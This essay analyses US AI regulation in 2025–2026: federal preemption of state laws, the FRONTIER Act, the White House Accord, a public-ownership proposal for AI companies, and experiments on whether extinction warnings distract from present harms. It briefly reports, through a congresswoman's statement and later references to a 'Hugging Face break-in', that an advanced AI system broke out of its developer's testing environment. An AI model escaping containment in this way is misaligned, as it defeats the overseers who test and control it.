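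Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that the government might turn to litigation because it had failed to get preemption through Congress. In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's old law as an example, two months after the state had repealed it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

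### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations that were narrower than the moratorium. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that Trump's advisers wanted to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority.

On June 4, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House proposed a different bargain in a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan led the group. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would make the largest developers follow federal safety rules. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people sell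 and use AI.

The federal rules resembled SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Large developers would publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53, the draft would also require these companies to hire private auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Its authorized budget would rise to $100 million a year from the $15 million it was then receiving, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

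Trahan's staff wrote that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California and New York, along with a similar bill awaiting signature in Illinois. They wrote that it would "preempt" other measures, such as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not make this distinction. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standard, but state legislatures could not have set a stricter one for model development.

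The draft also left unclear which laws it covered. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that a state law regulating the chatbots companies offer to the public could also require changes to how they train the underlying model. Judges would have had to decide whether such a law regulated the model's use or its development.

On the day the draft came out, the House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, refused to support it. The labor federation AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to preemption, as Roll Call reported in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Industry groups also had complaints, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Scalise supported preemption but wanted a different committee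 chairman to write the bill.

On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress to demand that it remove the preemption clause, as Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The nearly even party mix shows that the dispute was mainly between the states and the federal government, since legislators in both parties had the same reason to resist losing power to Washington.

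### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after releasing the draft. It focused on catastrophic risk and would override fewer state laws than the draft. Developers would report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and the government could halt a model's deployment.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, shows how quickly events had moved beyond the original debate. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and described the bill as an imperfect first step.

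The revision won over some of the draft's opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed preemption in June, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes one from Anton Leicht, who had warned against building a mass movement for AI safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he thought it would be hard to pass. Trahan's collection contains only endorsements, so it leaves out anyone who still disagreed.

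Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the remaining critics, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the new auditing market would take years to establish. The revised bill had also dropped the three-year limit, which Trahan's staff had defended in June as a way to force Congress to stay involved. Its removal weakened one of their own arguments. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

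Blackburn had made much the same argument the year before. Opponents of preemption kept using it because it appealed to people who disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. A conservative who worried about children and a union that worried about jobs could both refuse to give up state protection in return for a promise from Congress. The argument also changed the proposals. In 2025, the House voted to stop nearly all state AI regulation without replacing it, but by July 2026 the leading preemption bill contained a federal safety regime.

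### After the midterms

Congress came under more pressure to act that September. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, announced an appeal she led with fellow Democrat Don Beyer. Eight days later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to regulate AI quickly without taking away states' ability to oversee the industry. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison added, in his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), that states should have full authority to enforce any federal rules.

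The Democratic victory in November gave House Democrats the initiative. Lieu had said in June that his commission would have its own plan ready by the end of the year for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Axios had predicted that such a plan, rather than Trahan's bipartisan bill, would probably become the basis for legislation if Democrats won. A plan that set a federal floor would let stronger state laws stay in force, which would satisfy the attorneys general and the labor and civil liberties groups that opposed the June draft but give companies less of the uniformity they wanted. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected different state rules to survive the election but thought a federal standard had become possible.

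### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption can make a democratic argument as well as an economic one. Training one model for California and another for Texas would be costly for a developer, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for the whole country, even though Texans can't vote in California's elections. In his order, Trump complains that some state laws regulate beyond their borders. On this view, preemption returns the decision to Congress, the only legislature that all Americans elect.

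They also argue that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups that can't afford many lawyers. The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Trahan's staff planned for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which know far more than any state legislature about biological and nuclear weapons. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards before the technology "outruns us".

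The argument about compliance costs is weakest for the laws on catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the rules in California, New York and Illinois were so similar that the federal draft could adopt most of them. One difference was that New York and Illinois gave companies less time than California to report an ordinary safety incident, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Costs are a bigger problem under laws like Colorado's, which affect many ordinary businesses, but the June draft would have left most rules on the use of AI in place. It would have given small developers some relief by overriding California's rule on training data, which applies to companies of any size.

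The complaint about state borders is also weaker than it seems, because a state law is not illegal just because companies elsewhere have to adapt to it. States often pass laws that affect producers in other states. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped conditions, even though most of that pork came from other states. Congress can override such laws.

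Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, argued that the June draft turned the existing minimum of protection into a federal maximum. Trahan's staff compared the draft to the Clean Air Act, which states and the federal government enforce together. But the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power plants, while the draft would not have let them set stricter rules for the development of AI models.

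The democratic argument is stronger, but it depends on Congress passing a law. If Congress never does, a Texan gains nothing from moving the issue there.

### Voluntary tests and a private bargain

While Congress debated, the White House and the companies were making decisions without it. Days before Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models. Developers could let federal agencies examine a model for security risks for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

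Federal officials soon acted more forcefully. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in Lawfare, concluded that the government was licensing models in practice. Congress had never voted on whether federal officials should have the power to stop the use of particular models, whereas California's legislators had voted on SB 1047's limits on dangerous releases before Newsom vetoed them.

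The public could learn little about how the system worked. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were withholding information about it. Even an independent central bank usually publishes and explains its decisions. Voters had less information here. Because the arrangement was voluntary and its details were secret, they couldn't look up a rule or clearly identify who was to blame.

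The companies took on more formal responsibility on September 29, when their leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls would follow a month later, so the companies would have to choose auditors before knowing the standards.

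SB 1047 would have legally required outside audits. No federal law required the audits promised in the Accord, so a company that broke its promise might risk little beyond Trump's displeasure. In November, the Justice Department, which already had a task force to challenge states that regulated AI, created another to pursue the misuse of AI and coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving the technology. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described the new task force as the department's main link to the White House task force on AI.

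These arrangements are the best evidence for the fourth prediction. Officials and companies decided whether the public could use certain models, who would check the companies' safety work and how much outsiders could find out. The FRONTIER Act would also have relied on private auditors, which Trahan's staff had defended in June as "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. But Congress would have set up that arrangement by law and could have changed it later, whereas the Accord was made by a president and a few companies.

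### Public conflict alongside delegation

Public dispute over AI grew in 2026, as state legislators, unions and attorneys general became more active while federal officials gained power over releases. The critics had expected this delegation of power to quiet the dispute.

The deadlock in Congress can explain much of this. People who disagreed about preemption could block each other's bills, which left the president and the companies able to act without a vote. On this account, open dispute made delegation more likely because it prevented a law.

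Schattschneider's theory suggests another explanation, that the companies made a voluntary agreement to keep the fight from spreading. The timing fits, since the Accord came five days after the attorneys general asked Congress to act. But the White House had other reasons to want an agreement that month. A departing Anthropic researcher had just publicly warned of catastrophe, and the heads of four companies had endorsed a slowdown. The June testing order came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have been a response to the summer's alarm. The dates alone can't show what the companies or the president intended.

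Delegation also gave opponents new targets. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, in violation of state laws against deceptive business practices. These laws apply to every industry, so a clause that overrides only AI laws would probably leave them intact. The suits moved part of the dispute to the courts, but elected officials brought them, since voters choose the attorney general in most states.

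### Whether preemption removes a choice or moves it

Preemption can do either, depending on who gets the decision that a state loses.

| Proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws | Who would decide instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce most of them for ten years, later five | Mainly companies | The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | They stayed in force, but states risked lawsuits and lost grants | Judges, agencies and officials who award grants | Colorado replaced its law before any ruling |
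| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | States could not regulate the development of models for three years | Congress, the Commerce Department and private auditors | Its sponsors revised it after criticism |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A narrower override with no time limit | The same, with a government power to halt deployment | Not law by early December |

The moratorium would have taken decisions about AI rules out of politics until Congress acted. The two bills of 2026 would have moved those decisions from one set of elected politicians to another, and then partly to auditors and officials. The FRONTIER Act could also have left a temporary gap if the state rules had ended before the federal ones were working.

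The fourth prediction is therefore right about the federal government's dealings with the leading companies but wrong about legislatures as a whole. Congress repeatedly refused to take power away from the states, and California and New York passed binding laws. The push for preemption came mostly from people who stressed competition and innovation. Many who warned of catastrophe defended the states, though some accepted a narrow override of state laws in exchange for a strong federal law.

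Moving a decision to Congress can still leave fewer options, even though voters elect its members. With 50 legislatures, people who lose in one state can try another, and other states can copy a law that works. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. If the moratorium had passed, neither state could have counted on enforcing its law, and Trahan and Obernolte would have had no state safety laws to copy.

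## Whether the disputes reached questions of power and the economy

The critics' case depends mainly on their fifth prediction, that disputes over AI risk do not address power or the economy. Legislators, protesters and candidates could have fought hard over AI without asking who should own it.

### Four episodes

The table below covers four of the best-known episodes and shows what people could decide in each. "Partly" means people could decide part of the question, and "barely" means someone raised it but little depended on the answer.

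| Episode | What may be built | Who owns it | Who gains or pays | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Partly | Barely | Partly | Yes |
| Demands for a pause, 2023 and 2025 | Yes | No | Barely | Yes |
| Senate vote on the state-law moratorium, 2025 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | No | No | Partly |

SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it would not have limited what they could train. It would have created a public computing cluster without changing who owned the companies' own computers. The bill addressed who pays for serious harm, since developers could have owed damages, but legislators removed its rules on pricing and access. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to block a company's actions.

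The two pause appeals went furthest on the question of what may be built, since they asked for a halt to the most powerful systems. Neither took a position on ownership. The 2023 letter raised job losses but proposed nothing for workers. Both appeals held that companies should not decide alone.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote settled who could regulate AI, but not what the rules should be. The vote was also about money because of the state laws at stake. Tennessee's law against AI copies of musicians' voices, for example, helps determine who profits from a singer's voice.

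The Accord left the least for the public to decide. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The one-page document called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. A board could use these controls to stop a release, but voters could not, and Trump called the agreement only "morally binding". The Accord also mentioned future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

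In these four episodes, people often argued about who could say no to an AI company and hardly ever about who should own one. The fifth prediction therefore fits the evidence better than the others did. But the right to forbid a release is a form of economic power, because a company cannot sell a model it may not release. The choice of episodes also favors the prediction, since all four concerned safety or regulation, and people who wanted to change who owns AI might have raised the issue elsewhere.

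### Half of the stock

On June 18, 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 percent stake in each of the largest American AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil income. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI business so that the public could own part of it.

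A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund could initially pay out 5 percent of its value each year. At a value of $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

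Sanders's office said that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. This is only half right, because the fund and the dividend would still shrink, even though the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

The bill directly addresses all but one of the table's questions. It would change who owns AI, who gains from it and who can say no to it. It would not itself ban any system, though Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

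Opponents could not ignore the idea, partly because some had their own versions. Four days after Sanders introduced the bill, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was looking into a government stake in AI companies so that Americans could share in the gains. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance, so that they earn from them directly and depend less on taxes and benefits later. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was floating a 5 percent share for public funds.

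With half the votes, a public commission could block a company's actions, while with 5 percent it would collect money but could not block anything alone. Under Altman's version, who gains would therefore be up for decision, but control would stay where it was.

Others rejected public ownership outright. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argued that the plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason to never let them fail. This objection also matters for safety, because a government that has promised every citizen a dividend from AI stock would find it harder to order a pause that might halve the stock's value. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, replied that critics of such deals were overlooking the civic benefits of public ownership.

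Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. News of the Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the result, because the article appeared earlier, on July 12. Support might fall if the companies campaigned against the plan. No legislature had voted on anything like it.

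By the summer of 2026, proposals about ownership were common and prominent enough that a president or the head of OpenAI could not ignore them. The fifth prediction was therefore wrong about American politics that year. It could still be right about disputes over risk, if the ownership proposals did not come out of those disputes.

### Why they proposed it

Sanders argued mostly from older economic concerns. His essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, written shortly before the bill, has one sentence on the fear that AI might escape human control with catastrophic consequences, and the rest is about wealth. He argued that the public should share in the proceeds of AI because companies had built it from the books, songs and code of millions of people without permission or payment. He compared AI to oil, and a socialist could have made much the same argument about any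 industry that profits from a common resource.

The timing also suggests that the alarm of 2026 did not lead to the bill. Sanders introduced it a month before the break-in and three months before the separate bill to ban superintelligence. Trump argued for a stake as a way to share the gains, and a few months later he called the fear of catastrophe a hoax.

The companies instead based their arguments on forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do. In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund and faster-acting safety-net programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder adds that the twelve-page paper recommended higher capital gains taxes on top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence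 Age* (2026) justifies the proposals by arguing that small policy changes won't be enough "as we move toward superintelligence".

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* connects safety and economics most closely. It proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. It also warns that AI could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, and suggests a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Both the safety and economic arguments rest on the forecast that AI will soon do most mental work better than people. If that is right, the same model may be able to help design a weapon and replace an accountant.

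Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page, makes the economic proposals depend on how bad things get:

- At around 5 percent unemployment, it proposes training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies.
- At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and consider paying companies to replace workers more slowly.
- At unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company stock.

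Under this plan, the public would get a substantial share of AI companies only after a large part of the workforce had lost its income. Sanders would transfer the stock before that happened. The timing affects who has power in the meantime, because people who have lost their jobs can no longer bargain by threatening to strike.

Some writers doubted the companies' motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that OpenAI published the paper as it faced rising competition and prepared to sell shares to the public. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that AI companies might want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government with a large investment in OpenAI would hesitate to let it go bankrupt. The companies'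 self-interest is a reason to look at how much control they would give up under each proposal, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

A few people did argue for public ownership directly from the risk of catastrophe. In *Norway Should Buy OpenAI*, Jones (2026) wrote that the technology should not stay in private hands because AI companies recognized the danger of catastrophe but resisted safety standards. Jones's newsletter has a small audience, and the argument appears there alongside others about unemployment and the unpaid use of people's data. Few politicians had argued for public ownership on the basis of catastrophic risk.

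### Public computing inside a safety law

California provides the best example of an economic proposal that advanced because of a dispute over catastrophe. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster first proposed in SB 1047, and requires a state agency to deliver the planning group's report by January 1, 2027.

Supporters of CalCompute argued for it on grounds of fair access. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) called it a template for the federal government and compared it with Empire AI, New York's $400 million computing project for universities. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a group that works on economic inequality, California director Teri Olle said the investment in computing power would allow for AI innovations that "serve the public for generations to come". The group's campaigning arm had co-sponsored SB 1047 with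 an AI safety organization.

However, this alliance produced only a modest result. SB 53 required the planning group to design a cluster but not to build one, and according to a California Legislature analysis, the group would exist only if legislators funded it.

Experts on AI risk also worried about economic power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 23.5 percent of the experts put the centralization of power among their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. Safety bills almost never addressed ownership, but this does not mean that people who study AI risk had overlooked it. They may have thought it was harder to solve with a bill, or that including it would lose them allies.

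### The distraction argument

Many critics make the more specific claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In a well-known version from 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm into premises. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The paper finds the first premise weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm more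 simply. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harm, since some of it could pay for work on present problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether people get distracted, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

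The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. Across the experiments, the questions covered whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

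Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harm on the same question also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

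Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, although one result fit the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction. But the same group rated present harms as slightly more likely, and neither effect appeared in the larger third experiment.

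Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they read. This is consistent with the surveys in which people ranked concerns about jobs and children above extinction.

The study is good evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or jobs, but it cannot show how such warnings affect a legislature's agenda. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee has to divide its time between subjects such as biological weapons and gig workers' pay. The experiments also tested only the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, while legislators hear from lobbyists for years. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away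 from present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result for individuals but leaving open how institutions set agendas and distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

### What legislators paid attention to

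The evidence about agendas is much weaker. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission one listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

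This sequence fits the distraction argument, but it also fits ordinary lobbying, since companies had reasons to want a weaker law whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril suggests that executives promoted the danger to escape regulation. He also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement, but a nonprofit published it, and hundreds of other people signed it.

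Some politicians resisted the shift. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In the United States, Colorado passed its law against AI discrimination in 2024, a year after the extinction statement. A better test would compare the committee time and staff each subject received before and after 2023, both in legislatures where the warnings were prominent and in those where they were not.

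### The critics' answer

Critics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reply that a heated dispute may leave the basic social and political order unchallenged. Swyngedouw argues in *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* that people may disagree about which technologies to use and how urgently to act, but not about the social and political arrangement that produced climate change.

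Much of the dispute over AI fits this description. Legislators argued over whether companies should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days and whether auditors should be public officials or private firms, but the same companies would build AI whichever side won.

A version of the answer that allows no exceptions would be impossible to test. A determined critic could say that even Sanders's fund accepts the stock market and gives Americans a financial interest in the growth of AI companies. By that standard, only ending capitalism would count as political. The critique would then be true of almost every dispute in American history, and we would learn nothing from it about AI risk in particular.

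Swyngedouw offers a more usable standard when he describes democratic politics as a search for "a more equitable distribution of social power". By that standard, it would count against the critics if a dispute that began with warnings of catastrophe led to a serious proposal to move ownership or control away from the companies, and if powerful people had to fight it or adopt part of it. It would support the critics if such proposals were reduced to payments that left the companies in control, or succeeded only where nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

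The evidence so far is mixed. Sanders's bill meets the standard for content, and Trump and Altman both responded to the wider idea, but the bill owed little to warnings of catastrophe. The ban on superintelligence came out of those warnings and would take a decision about what to build away from companies altogether, though it would not change who owns them. CalCompute grew out of a dispute over catastrophe but is small. Altman's 5 percent looks like the kind of scaling back that critics would predict.

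Luccioni and LaCroix go further than Swyngedouw, arguing that protest against "AI" can make the companies stronger. By treating many different technologies as one powerful agent, they say, protesters repeat the industry's own account of its products and help raise its market value. Events in September 2026 seem to support this only weakly. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies must disclose serious risks to investors, and Anthropic's revenue explains the valuation more simply.

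Luccioni and LaCroix's own examples also count against the claim that protest strengthens the companies. If it did, those facing the most opposition should find it easier to raise money, win permits and avoid new laws. But Luccioni and LaCroix list places that had temporarily halted data center construction after public opposition, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. Permits, at least, became harder to get there, and being unable to build hurts a company even if the protesters confused chatbots with killer robots.

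The belief that nothing can change also exists among people who don't fear extinction. *The Stories We Govern By* compares one text each by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harm. It concludes that all three camps can narrow the options, since the first favors centralized control, the second rejects regulation, and some critics of present harm regard reform as futile. One text from each camp is too few to show how common the attitude is.

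### Naming someone to blame

The evidence may also support structural language less than its defenders would like. Most of these fights were about catastrophic harm that identifiable companies might cause. SB 1047 put its duties on developers, and California sued OpenAI after the July break-in. If the public rarely heard AI's dangers blamed on competitive pressure rather than on anyone in particular, the fact that people did not stay passive cannot show that such language is harmless.

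The critique of structural language therefore remains largely untested. What has failed is the broader claim that warnings of catastrophe keep people out.

One possible explanation is that a dispute starts when someone names a responsible party. The 2023 extinction statement named none, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Less than a year later, the campaigning arm of the nonprofit behind the statement co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that dealt with similar dangers but imposed requirements on developers. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and members of Congress and people in Hollywood joined the fight.

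*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) comes closer to a structural argument. It argues that the political and social effects of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, which connects present harm with extinction more directly than most campaigners did. It ends by calling for more research and does not identify a company for campaigners to confront.

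But naming someone may not explain the difference. SB 1047 could also have cost companies money, while a one-sentence statement could not. Any law has to specify who must obey it, so a search for legislative fights will always find named parties. Stop the AI Race makes the distinction less clear, because it blamed competition but addressed its demand to particular chief executives.

Critics of the industry also describe its harms as structural. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that talk of human-level AI, national competition and inevitable progress hides how the industry concentrates its power. Such concentration is a structural harm because it can grow without any company breaking a rule. Sanders made it a political issue by linking it to Musk, Altman and Amodei and proposing to take half of the largest companies' stock.

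Nobody has yet separated the effect of blame from the effect of cost, though Hoes and Gilardi's method would suit the problem. Researchers could give two groups the same account of a harm and the same proposed law, tell one group that competition caused the harm and the other that a named company did, and compare the groups' willingness to sign a petition.
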